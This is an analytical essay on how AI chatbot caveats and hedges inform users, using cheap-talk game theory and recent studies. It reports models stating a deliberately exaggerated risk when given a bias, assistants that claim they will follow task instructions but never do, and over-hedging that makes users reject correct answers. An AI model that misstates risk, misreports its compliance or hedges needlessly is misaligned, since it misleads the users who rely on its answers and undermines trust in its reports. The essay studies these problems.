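For b = 0.12, the left side is 0.48 with two intervals and 1.44 with three, so there can be at most two messages. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48) / 2 = 0.26. The chatbot sends one message when the risk is below 0.26, and the user responds with a caution of 0.13. It sends the other when the risk is above 0.26, and the user responds with 0.63. At a risk of exactly 0.26, the developer's ideal is 0.38, halfway between the user's two responses.

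The reassuring message is much more precise than the warning, and users have reason to believe it because the developer would prefer them to be cautious. The warning covers every risk from 0.26 to 1, so a user with a risk of 0.30 takes the same precautions as one with a risk of 0.95. A developer that wants users to be less cautious by 0.12 instead gives precise warnings, which apply only to risks above 0.74, and broad reassurances that cover everything below that.

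A smaller bias allows finer distinctions, with up to seven messages at 0.01, four at 0.04 and three at 0.08. At 0.25 or more, only one message remains, so the user learns nothing from it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that the size of the vocabulary doesn't affect this limit. A developer with a bias of 0.12 could train its model to use ten grades of warning, but users who understood its motives could still distinguish only two levels of risk.

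This vagueness hurts both sides. With two messages, the user's expected loss is 0.035, compared with 0.083 with no message and 0 with full information. The developer's loss always exceeds the user's by b², because the user matches their caution to the average risk for each message, without adding the extra caution the developer wants. With these payoffs, a developer that could commit to a messaging rule in advance would reveal every risk exactly.

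### The worked example without commitment

In the worked example, the user can only act or not act. The benevolent developer has no reason to mislead the user, so honest caveats are an equilibrium even without commitment.

The blame-averse developer wants the user not to act, however confident the model is. If a caveat ever deterred the user, this developer would add one to every answer. The caveat would then be a blanket disclaimer, which a Bayesian user ignores. So caveats have no effect in equilibrium. The user acts on all 1,000 answers and gets 0.20 per answer, while the developer gets nothing.

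Both sides would prefer honest caveats, which would give the user 0.56 and lead them not to act on 300 of the answers. But once the user trusted the caveats, the developer would gain by adding them to confident answers too. Arieli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, then under mild assumptions a cheap-talk outcome is efficient only when the receiver always takes the sender's favourite action. The engagement-seeking developer has the same problem. Its cautious user never acts, so both get 0, although honest caveats would give the user 0.35 per answer and lead them to act on 700 answers.

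A developer that shares its users' payoff but also gets a bonus of c each time they do not act may still be honest. If c is below 0.80, the developer gains nothing by adding a caveat to a confident answer, so honest caveats are an equilibrium. If c is above 0.80, caveats give users no information. Even then, the developer could use partly informative caveats if it could commit in advance to a rule for when to add them.

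### Babbling and boilerplate

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. With AI caveats, the developer would place them without regard to the model's confidence, so users would be right to ignore them, and the developer would gain nothing by placing them more carefully.

Babbling can occur even when the two sides want the same thing. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a sender sees which of two equally likely states is true, a receiver has to match it, and both earn 1 if the receiver succeeds. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, and a two-word code raises this to 1. But a pair of learning systems can settle into ignoring the code, because neither gains by being the only one to use it. Garrido-Merchán concludes that such a pair needs something to steer it towards the better equilibrium, and that a larger vocabulary or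 a better training algorithm wouldn't help.

Boilerplate caveats resemble babbling in a cheap-talk model because a Bayesian user learns nothing from them. They do not prove that the developer's interests conflict with the user's, since both could be stuck in a bad equilibrium even if their interests align. Unlike babbling, boilerplate still affects users who take caveats literally, and it may lead them to reject good answers.

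Developers and users would both gain by leaving such an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. At a bias of 0.12, moving from one message to two lowers each side's expected loss by 0.048. If the two sides always use the most informative equilibrium, the receiver also does better the closer their preferences are.

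### What silence means

In the worked example, a missing caveat is good news about the answer, but in models of verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, silence is bad news. Grossman and Milgrom began this approach in 1981, and Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts it with cheap talk. Suppose every seller of a product can prove its quality. Buyers treat all silent sellers alike, so the best of them gains by showing its proof. The next best then has the same reason to do so, and this continues until only the worst seller is silent, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has the lowest quality.

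Sellers reveal proof of quality that a bad seller doesn't have, while a caveat reveals doubt, and a chatbot needs no proof of confidence to leave it out. A developer seeking engagement can therefore omit caveats from doubtful answers as easily as from confident ones. For silence to count against an answer, the chatbot would need evidence that usually exists only for right answers, such as a link to a reliable source that the user can open and read. If a chatbot gave such links whenever it could, users would have reason to doubt an answer without one.

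Even then, silence might be ambiguous. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can stay silent and look like one with no result, so buyers no longer assume the worst when a seller is silent. Likewise, a missing link could mean only that the chatbot hadn't searched.

People also tend to trust silence too much. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders could disclose verifiable information or stay silent. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they predicted receivers' reactions accurately. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Chatbot users may be even less suspicious of a missing caveat, since they have no reason to expect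 one on a good answer.

### Credulous users and the cost of lying

The equilibria above assume that all users understand the developer's motives. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add receivers who believe whatever they read. Suppose a share q of users are credulous, the rest know how the developer chooses its messages, and the developer cares about the average level of caution. In their simplest example, applied to caveats, the equilibrium message is

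stated risk = x + b / q

If all users are credulous, the chatbot states x + b and they do exactly what the developer wants. If half are credulous, it states x + 2b. With a bias of 0.12, it then states a risk of 0.30 as 0.54. The credulous users choose a caution of 0.54, the others subtract 0.24 and choose 0.30, and the average is 0.42, the developer's ideal. The exaggeration grows as q, the share of credulous users, falls, so credulous users are misled most when few of them remain.

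Here the better-informed users learn the exact risk, which they can't do in ordinary cheap talk, and the conflict of interest harms only the credulous users. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason for regulation. Their example is a rule that separates a bank's research from its investment banking, which would protect naive investors without affecting those who already correct for the bias.

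This result requires a scale with no upper limit, but any real vocabulary has a strongest warning. Kartik studies the case with an upper limit, where lying carries a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. The penalty may be a fine, the effort of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. In equilibrium the sender exaggerates in nearly every state. Receivers can still work out the exact state when it is low, but the sender uses the same top messages for a range of high states. A chatbot that followed this pattern would use "seek medical help immediately" for moderately high risks as well as for emergencies, so users couldn't tell them apart. A higher penalty brings the messages closer to the truth. Developers might be able to create one by penalizing a model in training for warnings stronger than its evidence supports.

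### How language models play the game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the role of the sender. Each model received a state between 0 and 1, the bias and a description of the payoffs, and wrote one short message. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. One prompt was neutral, a second included an instruction to maximize the model's own payoff, and a third stressed accuracy and honesty. The researchers used 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt.

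The team first ran a preregistered test of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, with 12,000 calls. They then added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and two more prompts, bringing the total to 39,569 calls across eight models. The receiver was a statistical decoder, trained on other messages paired with their true states to estimate the state from the model's message.

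The researchers scored how much the messages revealed from 0, where they revealed nothing, to 1, where they revealed the state to the nearest twentieth of the range. They left Llama out of the averages because 16.4% of its outputs broke the required format. The last two columns of the table give the user's expected loss, first in the most informative equilibrium and then for a user who takes a message of x + b at face value.

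| Bias | Information, equilibrium | Information, models | Loss, equilibrium | Loss, x + b at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |

The models stated the true value plus the bias. This sent between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the stated numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The messages were therefore highly informative but literally false, and stressing honesty instead of payoffs made almost no difference. With no bias, every model stated the true value. Kartik and colleagues' formula also gives the true value plus the bias when every receiver is credulous.

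A user who knows that the chatbot's bias is 0.12 can subtract it from a stated 0.42 and choose the correct caution of 0.30. A user who doesn't know the bias chooses 0.42, which is too cautious by 0.12. Even this user loses less on average than a fully rational user in the most informative equilibrium, because a precise exaggeration leaves a smaller error than a vague but accurate warning. Suppose a user should follow an answer only when the risk is below 0.5. A user who takes the stated risk at face value wrongly rejects answers with true risks between 0.38 and 0.5, which are 12% of all answers. A rational user who gets only the two equilibrium messages wrongly rejects those with true risks between 0.26 and 0.5, or 24%.

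Real users may not know how much to discount a caveat, partly because the right correction differs from person to person. Huang and Ouyang, in *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, model an AI financial adviser that has no conflict of interest but is unsure what the investor wants. Its recommendation reflects its guess about the investor's preferences, and the investor has to correct for that guess. In simulations with 500 investor profiles, in which GPT-5 played both roles, the investor's final choice was 83.5% accurate when the adviser remembered only the last exchange and 88.3% when it remembered the whole conversation. A caveat written for a typical user could likewise overstate the risk for some people and understate it for others.

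The models may be open because openness leaves the sender with a smaller loss. The decoder learns to subtract any constant exaggeration, so at a bias of 0.12 the sender loses 0.0144 by stating x + b, but would lose 0.0496 by using the equilibrium intervals. The intervals are the sender's best choice only if the receiver already expects them. When a prompt gave the models the equilibrium number of intervals, the reasoning models could often state a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The other four models almost never did. But the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness reduced the sender's loss.

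It also doesn't show whether the models calculated the intervals or recalled a textbook formula. When the researchers gave them an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected the mistake with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

Training could change this behaviour. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned the game by reinforcement and tended to reveal less as the bias grew. People who play the game in laboratories also reveal less as interests diverge, though often more than theory predicts.

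The experiment is only indirect evidence about caveats, because the bias came from the prompt and the messages were mostly numbers. A developer's bias would more likely enter through training, where users can't see it, and users can't correct a verbal caveat like "this could be serious" by subtracting a fixed amount such as 0.12.

### Does training count as commitment?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk fits AI advisers better than Bayesian persuasion, because advisers usually write their messages after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, favors the persuasion model. Shin tested whether AI assistants follow instructions about how to do a task, such as opening each file individually. In 60 sessions with six models and no special emphasis on the instruction, the assistants agreed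 to follow it at least 90% of the time but never did. Shin blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for text that human raters prefer, and says this turns the model's text into a signal designed to persuade.

Commitment has two parts. The sender has to keep to its policy after learning the state, and the receiver has to know the policy.

Shin has a good case on the first part. A model's weights normally stay the same from one answer to the next, and Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights as a form of credible commitment. Writing the message after seeing the facts doesn't undermine that commitment, because the prosecutor's investigation also reports its findings afterwards, under a rule fixed in advance.

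But a fixed policy may be the same one a cheap-talk sender would have chosen. In the persuasion model, the blame-averse developer leaves caveats off some confident answers so that users keep paying attention to the others. Training that scores answers one at a time does little to encourage this. A rater who likes cautious answers gives a higher score to an answer with a caveat, but that score does not reflect how the caveat weakens all the others. Similarly, according to Garrido-Merchán, a learning system gets the advantage of moving first only if the other side has time to adapt fully to each version of its policy before the next update. If both sides adapt at the same rate, neither has committed to anything. A developer could come closer to persuasion by studying how users respond to caveats over several months and retraining its model accordingly.

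Shin's argument is weaker on whether users know the policy. Garrido-Merchán writes that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe "is not a leader". Shin doesn't ask whether users can observe the policy, and the results suggest that most don't know it. When nine people judged sessions from the text alone, the majority recognized none of the 15 in which the assistant had complied. A Bayesian user who knew that assistants nearly always agree, whether or not they then comply, would give that agreement almost no weight. Anyone the promise does persuade is taking it at face value, like the credulous receivers in Kartik and colleagues' model.

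Users could in principle learn a hedging policy from experience, much as the receivers in Jain and Perchet's model check a forecaster's record. In the worked example, answers with a caveat are right 45% of the time under the honest policy and 75% under the blame-averse one. A user would have to check about 30 such answers to tell the two policies apart with a 5% chance of error either way. Detecting the engagement-seeking developer would take about 300 checked answers without caveats, because its answers of this kind are right 90% of the time, compared with 95% under the honest policy.

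Few people could check that many answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about dizziness may find out whether it was right if they see a doctor, but if they stay at home and recover, they may never know the cause. The chatbot's hedging policy may also differ between medical and legal questions, or change when the developer releases a new model. The decoder in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment had none of these problems because it learned from 160 messages at a time, each paired with its true state. Jin and colleagues' receivers also needed repeated feedback before they became sceptical enough. A patient who asks about dizziness twice a year could not learn a chatbot's hedging policy, though a hospital could, at least until the next update, if it recorded thousands of answers along with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

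## How much a model's caveat, or its absence, tells the user

How much a user can learn from a caveat, or its absence, depends on how often the model adds caveats to right answers and how often to wrong ones. Researchers can measure both rates by asking the model questions whose answers they already know. Recent models hedge somewhat more often when they are wrong, but they give most of their wrong answers without a caveat.

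### Hedges on right and wrong answers

*Wrong with Confidence* tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each question appeared in full and again with its subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt included an instruction to be accurate and concise but nothing about uncertainty. Two raters coded each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or in between, which covered plain statements and weaker qualifiers such as "likely".

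Excluding replies that declined to answer or only asked for clarification, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so the likelihood ratio for an answer being right is about 0.45 with a hedge and 1.18 without one.

| | Worked example, selective caveats | Models in *Wrong with Confidence* |
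|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a caveat | 17% | 11% |
| Wrong answers with a caveat | 83% | 25% |
| Probability right, all answers | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Probability right, with caveat | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Probability right, without caveat | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.56 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal separates two groups, here wrong answers and right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. When an answer either has a caveat or doesn't, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the caveat rates (wrong answers minus right answers). The models' score is low mainly because most pairs are ties in which neither answer is hedged.

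A Bayesian user who knew these rates would give a hedged answer a 0.36 probability of being correct and an unhedged one 0.598. The hedge should therefore change what users do only if their threshold for acting lies between those figures, meaning they would lose between about 0.56 and 1.5 times what they stand to gain. Users with a lower threshold should act on every answer, and users with a higher threshold should act on none. In the worked example, caveats helped users with losses from 0.8 to 19 times the gain, and the largest benefit was 0.525 per answer. The largest benefit any user could get from the measured hedges is about 0.08 per answer.

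These questions were hard for the models, and the range would be higher if the models were right more often. Suppose the model in the worked example, which is right 80% of the time, hedged at the measured rates. A hedged answer would then be right with probability 0.64 and an unhedged one with probability 0.83. The user with a threshold of 0.75 would benefit from ignoring the hedged answers, but would get only 0.26 per answer, compared with 0.20 with no caveats and 0.56 with selective ones.

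An incomplete question gives a model an obvious reason for doubt. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of these questions and answered the rest with an error rate of 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named an assumed subject or mentioned that something was missing. These rates imply that an unhedged answer was right about 65% of the time when the question was complete and only about 51% of the time when it wasn't.

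The same models added safety warnings far more often. When the researchers asked harmless safety questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, between 90% and 99% of answers included a warning, depending on how the user introduced themselves. Users who claimed to be physicians or researchers got about as many warnings as anonymous users. People using these models would therefore see many warnings about dangers but few about the model's own errors.

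The 75.3% figure may overstate the problem for other chatbots. The request for concise answers could have discouraged hedging, the raters' middle level included some weak hedges, and the study tested no proprietary models. Fourteen questions also referred to answer options that the models weren't given.

### Confidence that doesn't reach the wording

A model might give a wrong answer without a hedge because its confidence in the answer is high, or because its wording doesn't reflect its low confidence. To tell these apart, researchers ask the model the same question many times and treat the share of consistent answers as its confidence. They call the wording faithful if it matches that confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

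*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 models on ten sets of questions for faithfulness, meaning how closely the decisiveness of an answer matched how consistently the model gave it. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two, with ten bands of confidence weighted equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, often sounding fully certain when their answers varied widely. Asking them to express uncertainty, using the best of four prompts for each set of questions, raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that some unhedged errors come with a usable sign of doubt.

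Even when models hedge, the same phrase can go with different levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They instructed the models to hedge when uncertain and calculated the average confidence that went with each phrase. Because this method defined each phrase by the model's own usage, "perhaps" could mean high confidence, as long as the model used it that way every time.

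For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a phrase predicted the confidence behind its later uses with a typical error of 11 percentage points on the same set of questions and 26 points on a different set. Most models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged statements. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged statements, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user who only has to decide whether to act doesn't need many levels of hedging. The change in a phrase's meaning between tasks is more serious, because someone who had learned what a chatbot's hedges mean on history questions couldn't rely on that for medical ones.

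Models also fail to use their stated confidence when they decide whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a choice with the same structure as the worked example. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a penalty of up to 100, which was stated in the prompt. By the same threshold rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 0.75 when the penalty is 3, 0.91 when it is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, their choices at penalties of 10 or more matched the rule between 12% and 62% of the time. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

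Wang and colleagues then applied the rule outside the model, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer would count. This raised every model's score, which suggests that a developer could do better by having a separate program attach caveats than by leaving the choice to the model. But on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties, every score was still below 0, the score a model would get by never answering. The models' average calibration error on those questions was between 0.47 and 0.85, so their stated confidence was a poor basis for even a perfect decision rule.

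### When the prompt produces the doubt

In other settings, models abstain too readily. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The researchers call this abstention inflation. The same change had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

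The wording of the third option hardly mattered. Models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", and one explained that it was using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". When Ling and colleagues removed the third option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

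This shows that the models abstained on many problems they could solve, but their abstentions may still have been informative. When they could choose "Unknown" but answered anyway, they were right about 91% of the time. A user with a threshold of 0.75 would have good reason to act on those answers and ignore answers that are right only 66% of the time, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 would lose a useful answer each time the model abstained.

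Another possibility is that a model that answers "unknown" is making a mistake about the logic rather than reporting its own doubt. In logic exercises, "unknown" often means that the premises neither prove nor refute the conclusion, and the two problem collections that Ling and colleagues used contain other items with that answer. This would fit the models' explanations, which attributed at least 94.6% of the abstentions to the problem rather than to the model's ability. It would also explain why there was little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which have no such conventional extra answer.

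The options in a prompt can change how often a model expresses doubt without changing what it knows. The effect was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in versions without that training, and it largely disappeared in the bigger models of the one family that the researchers tested at several sizes. A developer who adds "say so if you are unsure" to a chatbot's instructions might get more caveats in the same way. To find out whether the added caveats are informative, the developer would have to compare how often caveats appear on right and wrong answers, before and after the change.

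### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train models to put their own inconsistency into words. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds training examples in five steps:

1. Ask the model a question and take one of its answers at random.
2. Split the answer into separate claims. (The researchers skipped this step in their experiments, because nearly every answer contained only one.)
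3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim as the share of its other answers to the same question that don't contradict it. The researchers drew ten answers per question.
4. Choose a phrase that people associate with that level of confidence. Between 0.40 and 0.55 it is "possible", between 0.55 and 0.70 "likely", between 0.80 and 0.90 "very likely", and above 0.90 "certain".
5. Rewrite the answer with the phrase included.

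The researchers repeat this for all ten answers to each of several thousand questions, then train the model further on the results. Nobody has to supply the correct answers. The training set contains the model's own answers in roughly the proportions in which it gives them, so the training should change how the model words its answers but not the answers themselves. Afterwards the model hedges when asked only once.

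OLMo2 13B, one of three small models in the study, scored 0.52 for faithfulness before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges, and 0.78 after training. It scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training took about 2.5 hours on a single processor, so time and computing power are unlikely to be what stops developers from doing this.

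The method makes caveats depend on the model's confidence, as the selective policy in the worked example requires, but it doesn't improve how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives the same wrong name ten times out of ten is trained to present it as certain, and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their models can still be confidently wrong.

The lowest grades on their scale are also easy to misread. After training, OLMo2 13B described more than half of its answers on the hardest set of questions as "impossible" or "almost impossible". When it names a film's director and adds that this is unlikely, the caveat means only that the model would probably give a different name if asked again. A user could easily take it as evidence that the person named did not direct the film.

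### What a missing caveat implies

When a model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones, a Bayesian user becomes more confident in any answer without a caveat, including the wrong answers the model fails to mark. Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and adds caveats only to wrong ones. Its answers without caveats are then right more than 80% of the time, compared with 80% for all its answers.

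| Wrong answers with a caveat | Wrong answers left unmarked | Probability that an unmarked answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 150 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.98 |

As a model's caveats improve, fewer errors appear without one, but the user trusts each of those errors more. The cautious user with a threshold of 0.9 makes no mistakes if the model never hedges, but acts on 35 wrong answers if the model uses selective caveats. This user also acts on enough right answers to outweigh the errors.

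A user who overestimates how many errors the model flags has no such protection. For example, a user might know that the models in *Wrong with Confidence* are right 56% of the time, but assume that they hedge as selectively as the model in the worked example. That user would give an unhedged answer an 86% chance of being right, when the true figure is 60%.

The same inference affects how people read news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied the warnings that Facebook began to attach to disputed stories after the 2016 US election. Fact-checkers can review only a fraction of stories, so a headline without a warning may have passed a check or never been checked. The researchers model a reader who allows for both possibilities, and show that this reader believes a headline less if it has a warning and more if it doesn't.

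In one study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, six of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". That group rated the labelled headlines as somewhat less accurate than a control group did, and the unlabelled ones as somewhat more accurate.

A second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a more noticeable "FALSE" label and asked which stories they would consider sharing. According to MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, participants who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false stories. Participants who saw labels on some of the false stories would consider sharing 16.1% of those stories and 36.2% of the unlabeled false stories. If these rates didn't depend on how many stories had labels, fact-checkers would have to label about 32% of false stories to reduce the sharing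 of false stories overall. But a rational reader would infer less from a missing label when labels were rare, so the true break-even point is probably lower.

Pennycook and colleagues also found a remedy in labelling some of the true stories "TRUE". Suppose fact-checkers review a share k of true and false stories alike, and make no mistakes. If they label only false stories, every true story is unlabelled but only a share 1 − k of the false ones are, so a missing label has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − k) in favour of the story being true. If they label true stories as well, a share 1 − k of each kind is unlabelled, so the ratio is 1 and a missing label means only that nobody has checked the story. In the experiment, participants who saw both kinds of label would consider sharing 26.9% of the unlabelled false stories, slightly less than participants who saw no labels.

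A chatbot could similarly mark the answers it had checked against a source, so that users wouldn't mistake unmarked answers for checked ones. But news readers know that fact-checkers can't check everything, while chatbot users may assume that a model has assessed every answer it gives. They might therefore read even more into a missing caveat.

### Hedges placed on errors and hedges placed by the model

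The closest test with an AI system is *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). The researchers showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece, and GPT-4.1 picks one from a set of 24 and places it. The person can't see the board and can judge the placement only from the model's message. Participants took the role of the person giving instructions. After each placement, they could accept it, ask for a change, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The model had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

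People who saw the original messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the right ones, so the messages didn't help them tell the two apart. A second group saw the same messages with a precise description of the chosen piece, and accepted 57% of wrong placements and 79% of right ones. Two more groups saw the descriptions with hedges added to some, using the same wording for both groups. In one group, the researchers used the correct answers to put hedges on about half of the errors and on nothing else. In the other, they put hedges where GPT-4.1 was most uncertain, based on the probabilities it gave for each piece when asked separately.

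The table compares each hedged group with the group that saw only descriptions. In each cell, the first figure is the share of placements people accepted without hedges, and the second is the share they accepted when some messages included hedges.

| Placement | Hedges placed on errors | Hedges placed by the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge (caught error) | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
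| Right, with a hedge (false alarm) | none | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge (missed error) | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right, without a hedge | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

The fall from 59% to 34% was statistically significant, but the small fall on right placements in the same group was not. In the group with the model's own hedges, no change in acceptance was significant. Poelitz and colleagues treat the large drop on false alarms, from 87% to 49%, as descriptive only. Acceptance of all right placements in that group, hedged or not, fell by 18 points (p = 0.09). They conclude that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good, but their data are only weak evidence of harm compared with no hedges. The evidence that accurate placement helps is stronger. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong placements was 37 points with hedges on errors and 10 points with the model's own hedges,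 a significant difference.

The model's own hedges were weak evidence that a placement was wrong. The model hedged on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged placements were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements. A Bayesian user who knew this would hardly have reacted to a hedge. Participants, however, thought the model sounded about equally unsure in both groups when it hedged. Because the wording was identical, they couldn't tell from it that only one set of hedges was reliable.

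The missed errors give only weak support for an implied truth effect. With the model's own hedges, acceptance of unmarked errors rose from 56% to 62%, as the theory predicts, but the rise was not significant. With accurate hedges, when a missing hedge should be most reassuring, acceptance fell from 51% to 37%. One possible reason is that participants didn't know how often the model was right. The group that saw only descriptions rated the average placement 67 out of 100 for likelihood of being correct, far above the true rate. Seeing the model express doubt may have lowered participants' overall opinion of it, which could have outweighed any reassurance from a missing hedge. Participants were also judging recordings, so their choices had no consequences.

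In separate tests, Poelitz and colleagues found one reason why models miss errors. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all became more uncertain when an instruction was vague. But when the researchers instead added pieces that closely resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty barely changed. The models often switched to one of the similar pieces and were almost as confident in it as they had been in the right one. A rule that adds a hedge whenever a model's uncertainty is high would miss many of these errors, and the user would see the same confident message as for a correct placement.

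## When well-meant hedging makes decisions worse

In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, people seemed to reject more correct placements when the model hedged on them, although the evidence was weak. A proof more than seventy years old shows that hedging cannot, on average, worsen the decisions of a Bayesian user who knows the model's hedging policy. When caveats do make decisions worse, at least one of the proof's assumptions must have failed.

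### Why caveats cannot hurt a Bayesian user

The statistician David Blackwell published the result in 1951 and 1953. It compares two sources of information, which here can be two hedging policies for the same model. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three conditions, each of which implies the other two:

1. Someone could produce the second policy's messages by taking the first policy's messages and changing some of them at random, without looking at the answers again. This is called garbling.
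2. Any way of acting on the answers that is possible under the second policy is also possible under the first.
3. Every Bayesian user does at least as well under the first policy, whatever their prior and whatever they stand to gain or lose.

Deleting every caveat is a garbling of any policy, so a Bayesian user never does worse with caveats than without them.

A shorter argument also covers this special case. A user can always ignore a caveat and do exactly as well on average as they would have without it. A Bayesian user acts differently only when their new belief makes another action better. A graph of the user's highest expected utility at each belief shows the same result. The graph is convex because it follows the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. Since the posteriors average to the prior, the graph's average height at the posteriors is never below its height at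 the prior.

The guarantee holds only on average across answers, because even the selective caveat makes the user pass up some right answers. It also requires that the user knows the policy, updates correctly, and gets the same answer with or without the caveat.

### Caveats on confident answers

Over-hedging means attaching caveats to answers the model is confident in. A developer may do it to avoid blame or out of concern for users, but the effect on users is the same. Suppose that in the worked example the developer keeps the caveat on all 300 doubtful answers and adds it to a share x of the 700 confident ones. The new policy is a garbling of the selective one, so no Bayesian user can gain from the change, whatever the stakes.

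At first the user acts only on answers without a caveat. Each of these is worth 0.80 on average, so the value per answer is

0.7 × (1 − x) × 0.80 = 0.56(1 − x)

When x reaches 9/14, as it does under the blame-averse developer's policy, the value falls to 0.20. If the developer adds more caveats, a Bayesian user starts to ignore them, acts on everything and still gets 0.20. A literal user obeys every caveat, so the value keeps falling until it reaches zero.

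| Confident answers with a caveat | Probability right, with caveat | Bayesian user's value | Literal user's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 64% (9/14) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

Here, the literal user does worse than with no caveats only once about two thirds of the confident answers carry one. With less at stake, even the perfectly selective caveat leaves this user worse off. If a wrong answer loses 0.5 instead of 3, acting on every answer is worth 0.70, while obeying that caveat is worth only 0.65.

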